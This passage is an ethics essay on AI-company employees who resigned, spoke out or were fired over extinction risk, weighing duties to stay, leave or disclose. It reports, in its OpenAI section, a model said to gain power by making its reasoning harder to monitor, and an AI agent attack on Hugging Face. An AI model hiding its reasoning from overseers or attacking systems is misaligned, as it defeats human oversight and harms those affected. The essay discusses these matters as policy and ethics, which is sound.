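A few weeks before Robinson left OpenAI, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Two senior colleagues at Anthropic publicly agreed with him about the danger and kept their jobs. None of the three disputed the company's rating of its current models, so the case shows what people can still disagree about when they agree that a risk is grave.

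### What Coxon said and what he gave up

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model gains its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. He announced his resignation on 8 September in a series of posts, quoted at length in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, by building systems that improve themselves. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", its internal chat.

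Coxon's objection is mostly about how much risk is acceptable and who may accept it for everyone else. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call either company's safety work fake, but thought it inadequate to the pressure on it. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expected a company under pressure to race to cut corners eventually (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). In a TIME interview that The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* reproduces, he said he had not discovered anything in particular, but left because progress was speeding up and was not under control.

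Axios called him a whistleblower. He took his concern to the public, but he leaked no document and exposed no hidden incident. The closest he came to a revelation was saying that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press. If that is true, people outside the companies can't consent to the danger, because insiders play it down.

Coxon left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Anthropic went public in November, and nearly all of its 5,300 employees are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. He kept his shares in OpenAI, and The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that the cost barely affected his decision. The sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, but no evidence that he was right about the probability of a disaster, because people also give up money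 for mistaken beliefs.

### A forecast about the future and a rating of the present

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

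Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said he was speaking for himself. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that the most senior employees are the most worried, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He said developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

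Hubinger's 10% figure and the company's rating cover different risks. Anthropic's August report rated the risk from misalignment as low, and Hubinger repeated in a follow-up post that the risk from present models is low. He was worried about superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems start improving themselves. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* points out that the 10% was his personal view, not an official estimate. His wording supports this, because he wrote that "we" believe AI could kill everyone, but gave the number as what "I personally think".

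The two judgments are compatible, so Hubinger's 10% is not proof that the rating was dishonest, nor is the rating a reason to dismiss Hubinger's forecast. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 this year and 1.2% in each of the following nine years, the total over the decade is about 10%, but a report on this year's models could still fairly call their risk low. Readers could not use that report to decide whether to build next year's models. In August, Anthropic said it was "less confident" in its assessment than before and saw early signs of possible acceleration, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

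Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, concludes that the disagreement was never about the facts. That goes too far, because whether American companies could feasibly agree to slow down is a question of fact. Coxon thought incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement more feasible, and anyone who thinks one is hopeless has a much better reason to keep racing.

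### What one employee can change

At a 10% risk of extinction, and counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, the expected harm is 820 million deaths. Almost all of that danger would remain if Hubinger left, so a utilitarian would judge his choice by how much staying, leaving or speaking would change the chance of extinction, rather than by the total expected harm.

Imagine that a public warning by one employee has a 1 in 100,000 chance of bringing about an agreement that cuts the risk from 10% to 9%. The warning then lowers the chance of extinction by 1/100,000 × 1/100, or one in ten million, and

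8.2 billion × 1/10,000,000 = 820 expected lives.

This is a millionth of the total expected harm. It is still about sixty times the number of lives an FAA analyst could have expected to save by writing to the head of aviation safety about the 737 MAX, even if half of all crews would have failed. If the warning were equally likely to ruin an agreement, perhaps by convincing a government that superintelligence is a weapon it must have first, the expected number of lives saved would be zero.

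It is just as uncertain whether an employee who stays reduces or increases the risk. A safety researcher may find a method that makes later models less dangerous, and other companies may copy it. The same research may also help the company release its next model sooner, which pushes its rivals to hurry. Her good reputation may make the project look more responsible than it is. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes a debate in which the commentator Liron Shapira argued that if a company this worried about AI is building it, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". His opponent, Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to deal with the safety problem, but said it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

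The table shows two imaginary researchers who both put the risk at 10%. Each has estimated what staying in her job would do to the chance of extinction, in ten-millionths:

| Effect of staying | First researcher | Second researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety work that nobody else would have done | −3 | −2 |
| Faster progress at the company and its rivals | +2 | +3 |
| Net change in the chance of extinction | −1 | +1 |
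| Expected lives | 820 saved | 820 lost |

The first should stay and the second should leave. They have the same values and agree about the danger to within a fraction of a percentage point. They differ by one ten-millionth in each row, which is far too small to measure with any evidence. Coxon and Hubinger could have made opposite choices for the same reason, without either being a hypocrite or a coward.

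A researcher who admits that staying might do harm instead of good should also expect to make less difference. If she is 55% confident that staying saves 820 lives and puts a 45% chance on it losing 820, the expected gain is 82 lives. A single conversation could lower her confidence to 48%, and staying would then mean an expected loss of about 33 lives.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), thinks that only some of an act's unknown effects cancel out and can be ignored. Helping a stranger across the road may change who meets whom, and so who is alive a century from now, but there is no reason to expect those changes to be bad rather than good. An AI researcher deciding whether to resign has specific reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them against each other. More thought might still help her, so she can't just assume that good and bad effects are equally likely.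 But weighing the effects gives her no firm duty to stay or to leave.

Joe Benton took a third option. He left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's resignation became news, and arranged to join METR, the independent evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that the public won't find the political will to restrain AI while only the companies can see what their most advanced systems do. He also says it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack.

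The difference Benton made by moving is what he achieves at METR minus what he would have achieved at Anthropic, adjusted for who would fill each job in his place. A resignation that looks like a loss for safety may only move a careful person to a place where fewer careful people work. But METR depends on companies for access, and its review of the February risk report showed that a company can insist on a veto. Benton could also lose some of the information he used to see every day.

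### What Coxon's posts changed

Speaking out and leaving are separate decisions, and Hubinger and Marks spoke out while staying at Anthropic. Their posts probably carried extra weight because they still worked there. Nolan notes that earlier researchers had quit AI companies with similar warnings, but this time current staff endorsed part of the message.

More than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who agreed with him, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Hardly anyone could have predicted this reaction. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Lambert describes a fairly ordinary resignation over safety that happened to follow a summer of alarming incidents and breakthroughs. American opinion had also turned against data centres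 in February and March (Fortune, 2026). When Geoffrey Hinton left Google with a similar warning in 2023, no such backlash helped it spread.

Coxon therefore couldn't have met De George's fifth condition for a duty to disclose, which requires strong evidence beforehand that going public will prevent the harm. That doesn't count against his decision, since it only had to be permissible and he broke few confidences. But the episode should make other employees modest about their own forecasts. In August, a researcher could reasonably have put the chance of reaching 100 million people at 1 in 10,000, and a copy of Coxon's thread posted a month later might have reached almost nobody.

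Reaching people also doesn't by itself make them safer. Forlini (2026), also in Fortune, complained that the warning left the public anxious without saying what anyone should do. That is a little unfair, because Coxon had asked for agreements between companies and raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, though most of his 100 million readers could do nothing directly about either. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the messaging might be marketing before the companies sold shares. If many readers thought so too, the next warning will have less effect.

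### Whether someone less careful would take the job

Employees who stay often say that someone less careful would replace them if they left. Benton describes colleagues who feel trapped by a version of this argument. They think that if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take over, and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

The philosopher Bernard Williams made the problem famous in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers him well-paid work in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but his colleague replies that the research will go ahead anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will push the work along faster. A utilitarian would say George should accept, because he would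 earn a living and the weapons would be developed a little later.

Williams doubted that this could be the right answer. He thought that each person is specially responsible for his own actions, and that it is an attack on George's integrity to require him to drop his deepest commitments whenever someone else's behaviour changes which choice has the best outcome. Williams used "integrity" to mean acting from the convictions that make you who you are, which is more than being honest. Integrity and complicity both concern a person's own part in a wrong, but George could avoid complicity by luck, whereas he can have integrity only by acting from his own convictions.

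A critic can say that George is protecting his own conscience at the expense of whoever the weapons kill. That charge is serious if George is sure what the other man would do, and the example works only because Williams stipulates that he is. Real employees rarely know who will replace them. An AI company that has become notorious for frightening its own staff may attract applicants who are more careless than before, or more careful ones who want to help.

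The argument also combines two claims that are in tension. If a company can easily replace Coxon, he does little harm by training its models and little good by leaving, but a safety researcher who is just as easy to replace does little good by staying. Suppose a replacement would do 90% as well. A pretraining researcher who advances the company by one day a year then speeds it up by only about two and a half hours, apart from any delay in hiring. A safety researcher's contribution shrinks by the same proportion. To claim that staying matters a lot, she has to show she has something her replacement would lack, such as George's reluctance or a rare skill. Some people can show this. Benton says Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, so he may be one of them, while a recent graduate on his team may not be.

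"Someone else would do it" is different again from "my part is too small to matter". Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) addresses the second excuse. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit takes one person's bowl. The next week they have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice counts as a fraction of the total. A researcher who adds a thousandth of a model's capabilities therefore makes a contribution that counts, even if nobody would notice it missing.

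If another bandit is waiting outside to replace anyone who drops out, the beans will be taken whatever one bandit decides. Someone who cares only about outcomes must then consider side effects, such as whether the others will follow a bandit who refuses. Such effects may be larger in AI than they were for George, who could refuse only in private. Coxon's departure prompted hundreds of thousands of conversations, and perhaps a few people changed jobs afterwards.

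The same argument is much more doubtful when a whole company uses it. Anthropic's case for building powerful AI is that rivals will build it anyway and with less care, which assumes that Anthropic doesn't affect how fast they move. Shaya Zarkesh, an early employee who led a research infrastructure team, disputes this in an open letter published about three months after leaving. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that Anthropic accelerated the race by advancing the frontier itself, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and letting Chinese developers learn from its models' output. Similarly, if George's work had caused the rival laboratory to hire ten more chemists, his colleague's argument would have failed even on utilitarian grounds.

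### Rotblat and a reason that ran out

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the American atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb, and thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up on building one, so he left. His essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) explains why most of his colleagues stayed. Some wanted to see whether the physics worked, some expected the bomb to save American lives, and some feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let other people decide how to use what they made. Coxon gave TIME a similar account of Anthropic, saying that colleagues who accepted the race as inevitable had got on with their jobs and tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

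Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which the United States tested less than seven months later. He couldn't set an example either, because he had agreed to say he was leaving out of worry for his wife in Poland. The scientists who tried to use their influence from within did no better at first. In June 1945 a committee of project scientists under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited place before using it on a city, and the government declined. Rotblat went on to help found the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. People remember him partly because of this large achievement, and there is no list of physicists who left quietly and achieved nothing.

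The most useful part of his example seems to be that facts could remove his reason for staying. He could say what he was waiting to find out, and he acted when he found it out. An Anthropic employee who stays because rivals are less responsible could do the same by deciding now what would count as a rival behaving responsibly. Zarkesh suggests one candidate. OpenAI recently published how well its models predict text, which AI companies normally keep secret, without any promise that competitors would do the same. Zarkesh calls this an act of good faith, but admits that a limit based on that measure may suit OpenAI.

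### Motives for staying and for leaving

In October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked staff at the leading AI companies to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he writes that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved, telling himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find the fixes. He now thinks that company safety work is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model.

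Zarkesh argues that if Anthropic's employees believe their company is the one most likely to do good, they will see keeping it ahead as altruistic and find each compromise made to stay ahead easier to justify. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic first doubted whether it should research capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing towards AI that improves itself as desirable. Believing that rivals are dangerous also lets employees avoid the unpleasant thought that the more they trust OpenAI, the less reason they have to race it. Zarkesh didn't fully see this in their own reasoning until after leaving.

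Pay is a cruder motive, and becoming a millionaire probably has some effect on whether somebody finds the case for staying convincing. But money can't be the whole explanation. Hubinger was working on AI risk long before anyone could get rich from language models, and an employee who believes there is a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade has less reason to save for retirement.

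People who leave have motives too. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI and wants to hire the people he is addressing. Benton has a new employer to believe in. Anyone who gave up a fortune would rather think it was tainted. Motives are a poor guide to whether an argument is sound, but they are a good reason to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the judgment of the person making it. Zarkesh's list of policy changes is evidence of that kind. For example, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, which gives a researcher who joined because of that commitment a reason to reconsider that doesn't depend on her mood or finances.

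The best honest reason to stay is to influence the company from within, and Bengio grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with useful safety research and work on regulation, and more recently with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety. Somebody inside argued for those decisions, but it would be easier to believe that safety staff have influence if they could name a decision that would have gone the other way without them. A researcher who can't name one after three years at the company should lower her estimate of what another year would achieve.

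### Risk imposed on people who have not agreed

Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" expresses an objection that holds whether the risk is 2% or 20%. If you play Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger, you wrong him even if the chamber is empty, and using a revolver with a hundred chambers rather than six is no defence. Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, though other considerations can override that right. On that view, the companies owe a justification to people in Bhutan or Bolivia, who can't move away from the danger the way a neighbour of the Diablo Canyon reactors could.

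Nearly everything people do imposes some risk on others. Driving to a concert endangers pedestrians, and a plane might fall on someone's roof. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff's survey of the debate, *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012), shows why simple rules fail. If everyone had a right to be free of all risk from others, ordinary life would have to stop. If only the total balance of harm and benefit mattered, a company could put a few people in serious danger whenever enough others gained a little.

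Hansson argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, since drivers endanger one another, all get to travel, and the law makes careless drivers pay. AI development fits less well, since a few companies create the danger, their staff and investors take much of the profit, and nobody would be left to compensate after the worst outcome.

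So the objection does need a number, but only a very rough one. Hubinger's forecast of a 10% chance over ten years is about 1 in 95 a year. Road accidents kill roughly 1 in 7,000 of the world's people each year, so on his forecast AI is more than seventy times as dangerous as traffic. Someone who thinks his forecast is 100 times too high would put the risk at about 1 in 10,000 a year, a little below traffic. They might reasonably call that an ordinary risk of modern life, except that it would kill everybody at once. At one in a billion, the complaint about consent would be hard to take seriously. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, puts the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to the Free Press Journal. The objection from consent is strong on either his figure or Hubinger's.

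Defenders of the companies answer that the benefits are also enormous and would reach people who have no say. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could halve that number, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or 0.37% of everyone alive. A one-year pause would then be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points. Hubinger's forecast of the risk is high enough that a pause could do that, but someone who put the whole risk at 0.1% should oppose the pause. Halving deaths is a very generous assumption about AI, though, and even then most people may still get the benefit later, whereas extinction can't be undone.

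People would also disagree about whether to consent. A woman of 40 with an incurable cancer might gladly accept a 10% risk to herself for a good chance of a cure, while the parents of a healthy child might not. No decision could satisfy both, and waiting for everyone to agree would give each person a veto over everyone else's medicine. Usually a body that can speak for the people affected decides instead, as NASA's Administrator does when a launch endangers the public. For AI, that body would have to be governments acting together. Coxon's remark about Slack is most persuasive here, because an executive who believes there is a one in ten chance of killing everyone needs better authority than a board vote.

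Bengio writes that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." This is more convincing if it means that no company may decide for the rest of the world to accept an avoidable risk of catastrophe. Taken literally, it can't be right, because no policy would reduce the risk to zero and his own organisation builds AI too.

If training the next model wrongs billions of people, a pretraining researcher can't excuse his part by saying that someone else would do it, just as a getaway driver can't defend himself by saying that the gang had another driver ready. The objection gives Coxon a reason to stop that doesn't depend on whether his one-in-ten-million effect is positive or negative. It is weaker against Hubinger, whose job is to reduce the danger that others create. A doctor who treats injured soldiers isn't waging the war, although she may begin to doubt that if the army keeps sending her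 patients back to fight. Coxon had himself moved to safety research a week before he resigned, and found that it wasn't enough to lift his feeling of doom.

### Whether one in ten million should decide anything

Some people would say that a one in ten million chance is too small to create a duty, however many lives are at stake, but proposed cut-offs vary widely. The naturalist Buffon argued in 1777 that people should treat any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man has about that chance of dying in the next day and does not worry about it. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), also favours ignoring tiny probabilities, but his cut-off is around 1 in 2 quadrillion. The 820 lives would count under Monton's rule but not Buffon's, and the gap between the two suggests how arbitrary any cut-off is.

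There is a good reason to limit how much tiny chances of enormous harm count in a decision. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) describes a mugger who promises his victim a reward so vast that even a minute chance of his telling the truth seems to justify handing over the wallet. An employee who let tiny chances of enormous harm guide her decisions could be manipulated by anyone with a frightening enough story. Counting future generations makes this worse, because it multiplies the 820 lives by an unknown and possibly huge number without showing whether staying would save or lose them.

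But the AI case differs from the mugging. Hubinger thinks the catastrophe is quite likely, although any one person's effect on it is tiny, like a voter's effect on an election. Suppose 10,000 researchers could each lower the risk by one in ten million. Together they would lower it by 1 in 1,000, which is worth 8.2 million lives in expectation. If each ignored her own share, they would lose the whole reduction. Derek Parfit made a similar point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that when the stakes are very high, no chance is too small to consider.

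I think Parfit's point holds when the direction of the effect is clear. A researcher who finds that a monitoring system has been switched off should report it, even if there is only a one in ten million chance that this prevents a disaster, because reporting takes only an email and it is very hard to see how it could make extinction more likely. Resigning is a much greater sacrifice and might do harm. If a duty to resign rested on the number alone, she would have the duty when she thought resigning was 52% likely to help and lose it at 48%, and no colleague could tell her that she had neglected it.

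## OpenAI in October 2026 and the limits of speaking out

Evan Hubinger said publicly that AI might kill everyone, and he kept his job at Anthropic. According to The Standard, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted much the same forecast on 10 September 2026. Three weeks later, OpenAI fired him and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company says they mishandled sensitive information and that their opinions played no part. The three say their contacts with outsiders were ordinary safety work.

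### Two accounts of the dismissals

The background is a dispute about how AI models reason. Since late 2024 OpenAI has released models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Staff can read it to catch misbehaving models, and OpenAI's researchers used it to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. Companies could also build models that do more of their reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. These models might be more capable but would be harder to control.

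The fullest account of what happened next comes from the Wall Street Journal and appears in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, had drafted a similar one. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak dealt with Greenblatt because OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had brought in Greenblatt to help read the logs.

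On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, according to the Free Press Journal.

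| Question | OpenAI's answer | The researchers' answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did they mishandle sensitive information? | Yes, and the details are private | No, and nobody has told them in writing what the information was |
| Did their safety concerns play a part? | No | Korbak and Balesni believe so |
| Were the outside contacts proper? | Signal was not an approved channel, though this was not the only reason | The contacts were part of their work, and board members and executives knew of them |
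| Did they leak to The Information? | It suspected a leak but has published no details | No, and Greenblatt denies it too |

Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked the IT staff to remove it, and she reported the one sensitive message she opened by mistake. A spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

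Both sides agree that the researchers talked to outsiders and that some of them used disappearing messages. They also agree on the safety question. In a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express printed in full, OpenAI's research leaders accepted that keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. The leaders also referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three researchers had published. Nobody outside the dispute knows what that breach was. The company later mentioned a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

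The timing gives OpenAI's account some support. On 11 September Korbak publicly wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so. The investigation followed a suspected leak, and the company also questioned other people. But Korbak says he heard the reason only verbally, and that it concerned how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted by Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job."

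Wang also said the three were not the first to leave OpenAI under suspicious circumstances. In 2024 the company fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. A run of such cases could mean that OpenAI punishes its critics, or that it treats all leaks alike and its safety researchers talk to outsiders more than other staff do.

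The disappearing messages are weak evidence that someone leaked. Korbak calls them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Suppose 90% of leakers use them, as do 60% of researchers who have leaked nothing. Investigators who thought there was a 10% chance that a particular researcher was the leaker should then have raised that to only about 14% after finding the setting on the researcher's phone. The setting also erased messages that might have cleared the people who sent them.

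The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end outside oversight, but so far it has not. On 22 October the company said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside OpenAI to assess its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. If he is right, outside evaluators may still have access to the company but learn less from its staff.

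### What a promise of confidentiality covers

Confidentiality normally covers information, not opinions. Balesni could say that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone without revealing a secret. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes how OpenAI went further in 2024. It pressed departing employees to sign agreements that would have stopped them from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. Those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk, and the company backed down after press coverage. An agreement like that protects a company's reputation rather than its secrets, so an employee needs little justification for refusing or breaking it.

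A company has good reasons to keep a model's internal design secret. Competitors could copy it without paying for the research, and in this case there was also a safety reason. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's report confused but worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models nobody can monitor. A story that a model became more powerful by hiding its reasoning warns the public, but it also gives rivals a reason to try the same thing. An employee who leaked this out of concern for safety could make the danger worse.

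On the other hand, a promise between a company and its staff can't settle what either owes to everyone else, because the people a secret endangers never agreed that it should be kept. The most sensible way to respect both the promise and the people at risk is to reveal only what the warning requires. A researcher might tell an expert that the next model's reasoning will be harder to read, without explaining how the design works. Balesni says he did something like this when he took the company's secrets out of his proposal.

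### Evaluators, regulators and the press

Telling one expert is usually a smaller step than telling a newspaper. Fewer people learn the secret, and the expert may be able to show the employee that she is mistaken before anyone else is alarmed. But an outside researcher who has not promised the company confidentiality, and who often speaks to journalists, may be hardly safer than the press.

METR is a special case because it is already investigating the company, and it can't do that work properly if staff speak to it only through their managers. Boeing's authorised representatives knew of a test pilot's slow response to MCAS and never told the FAA, which shows how much an outside checker can miss. But a private conversation on a personal phone lets an employee steer an investigation without the company knowing, and leaves her with no record if the company later accuses her. She should use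 an approved channel if there is one, and keep a copy of what she sends.

Clear rules would help both sides. Korbak has asked for them, and in October Anthropic announced a deal that gives METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems. Anthropic's employees should share information with METR staff, except in categories such as model architectures. Researchers at Anthropic therefore know where the limit is, but unfortunately model architecture is the subject that worried Balesni and his colleagues. METR can test whether people can still read a finished model's reasoning, but it might not hear about a worrying design until the company has built it.

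Evaluators also lack a regulator's powers. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In the complaint, he accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has been transparent, and no court has tested the claims. If he is right, an employee with the missing records could help him in a way that METR can't, because Bonta can ask a judge to enforce his demands.

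Telling a regulator is also legally safer than telling an evaluator. A 2016 federal law protects people from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This protection doesn't cover disclosures to an evaluator such as METR. So an employee who chooses an evaluator because it seems more cautious may be taking the greater personal risk.

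### The unilateralist's curse

An employee who decides alone to reveal a secret may be one of several people who could have revealed it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that something any one member of a group can do alone will tend to happen whenever the most optimistic member favours it, even if everyone else sees that it is a bad idea.

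Suppose ten employees know the same secret, and publishing it would do one unit of net harm. Each honestly estimates the effect, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one unit, and publishes if she expects a net benefit. An employee will publish only if she errs by more than one standard deviation in the optimistic direction, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.841¹⁰, or about 18%, so the secret gets out about 82% of the time, even though no one is dishonest or unusually careless.

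An employee can allow for this by demanding a larger apparent benefit before she acts. If each of the ten waits until publication looks better than +1.12 units, the chance that somebody publishes falls back to 16%. The table also covers a disclosure that would in truth do one unit of good:

| How the decision is made | Chance of publishing if it does harm | Chance of publishing if it does good |
| --- | --- | --- |
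| One employee acts on her own estimate | 16% | 84% |
| Any of ten may act on their own estimate | 82% | Almost 100% |
| Any of ten may act, but each waits for +1.12 | 16% | 99.8% |
| One employee waits for +1.12 | 2% | 45% |
| Ten employees act on their average estimate | 0.1% | 99.9% |

With ten people, the higher bar almost never prevents a worthwhile disclosure, because someone will nearly always clear it. An employee who is the only person to know would be mistaken to use it, because she would then publish a useful warning less than half the time. So she needs some idea of how many other people know the secret and would be willing to reveal it, which is hard to judge in a large company.

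Comparing estimates works far better than either rule if the employees' errors are independent. But the errors of colleagues who read the same documents and talk to each other probably aren't fully independent. If all ten made exactly the same error, the secret would get out 16% of the time, as with one employee, and averaging their estimates would not reduce that.

If a company makes its staff afraid to discuss a danger with each other or with outside experts, they can't compare estimates and each of them has to judge it alone, which is when the unilateralist's curse is worst. By their own account, the three dismissed researchers had done roughly what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg would advise. Balesni had posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal in a company channel that included about two dozen staff, and had discussed his own proposal with a board member and a senior executive. The curse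 is a better argument against a secret source for The Information, if there was one, than against the three researchers.

The model is also a poor argument for leaving the decision to managers, because it assumes that everyone wants the same outcome and that mistakes are as likely in one direction as the other. A company loses sales and reputation when it admits to a danger, so its judgment is likely to lean towards silence. Suppose its managers underestimate the value of disclosure by two units on average. They would then approve only 16% of disclosures that would do one unit of good, and would hold back these useful warnings as often as a lone employee would publish them.

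Most employees are also reluctant to speak out already, because doing so can end their careers. That risk will stop some mistaken disclosures, but it makes speaking out depend more on an employee's courage and savings than on the quality of their evidence.

Telling an expert first adds a second judgment without giving the company a veto. If the expert is as error-prone as an employee but errs independently, and publishes the secret only if that seems right, the chance of a harmful disclosure in the ten-person example falls from 82% to 13%. A helpful disclosure would still go ahead 84% of the time. This may be the best reason to consider going to an evaluator a lesser step than going to the press. The benefit depends on the expert forming a separate opinion, so someone already campaigning for the employee's side is a weak check.

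### What an open letter can pool

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Wang, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. A statement like this seems to avoid the unilateralist's curse, since no single person decides.

The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks. People who disagreed with the letter don't appear on it, and some signers were probably influenced by the names already there. If 10,000 employees had considered signing, the 1,100 signers would be 11% of them, less than the 16% who would mistakenly favour a harmful disclosure in the example above. If only 1,500 had considered it, the letter would show broad agreement. To pool employees' judgment properly, the organisers would have had to record how many people declined and why.

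But the signers needed much less justification than a leaker does, because they revealed no secrets and governments could reject their proposal. The letter showed legislators that worry about the pace of AI extended well beyond a few unhappy researchers. Legislators still could not tell from it whether a particular company's risk estimate was wrong, because 1,100 people at competing companies can jointly publish only what all of them are free to say.

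In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an earlier letter about that restriction itself, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were still legal. They asked companies to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and to leave them free to go public if such channels failed or did not exist.

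This is close to De George's third condition, except that the company has to build the channels before it can expect employees to exhaust them. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signers gave few details. That was a fair criticism of the letter as a warning, but less fair to people who were asking for permission to give details. The kind of channel the signers proposed would have given Korbak and Balesni a recognised way to talk to an outside body, and made it harder for OpenAI to treat such contact as suspicious.

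### How federal law separates opinion from danger

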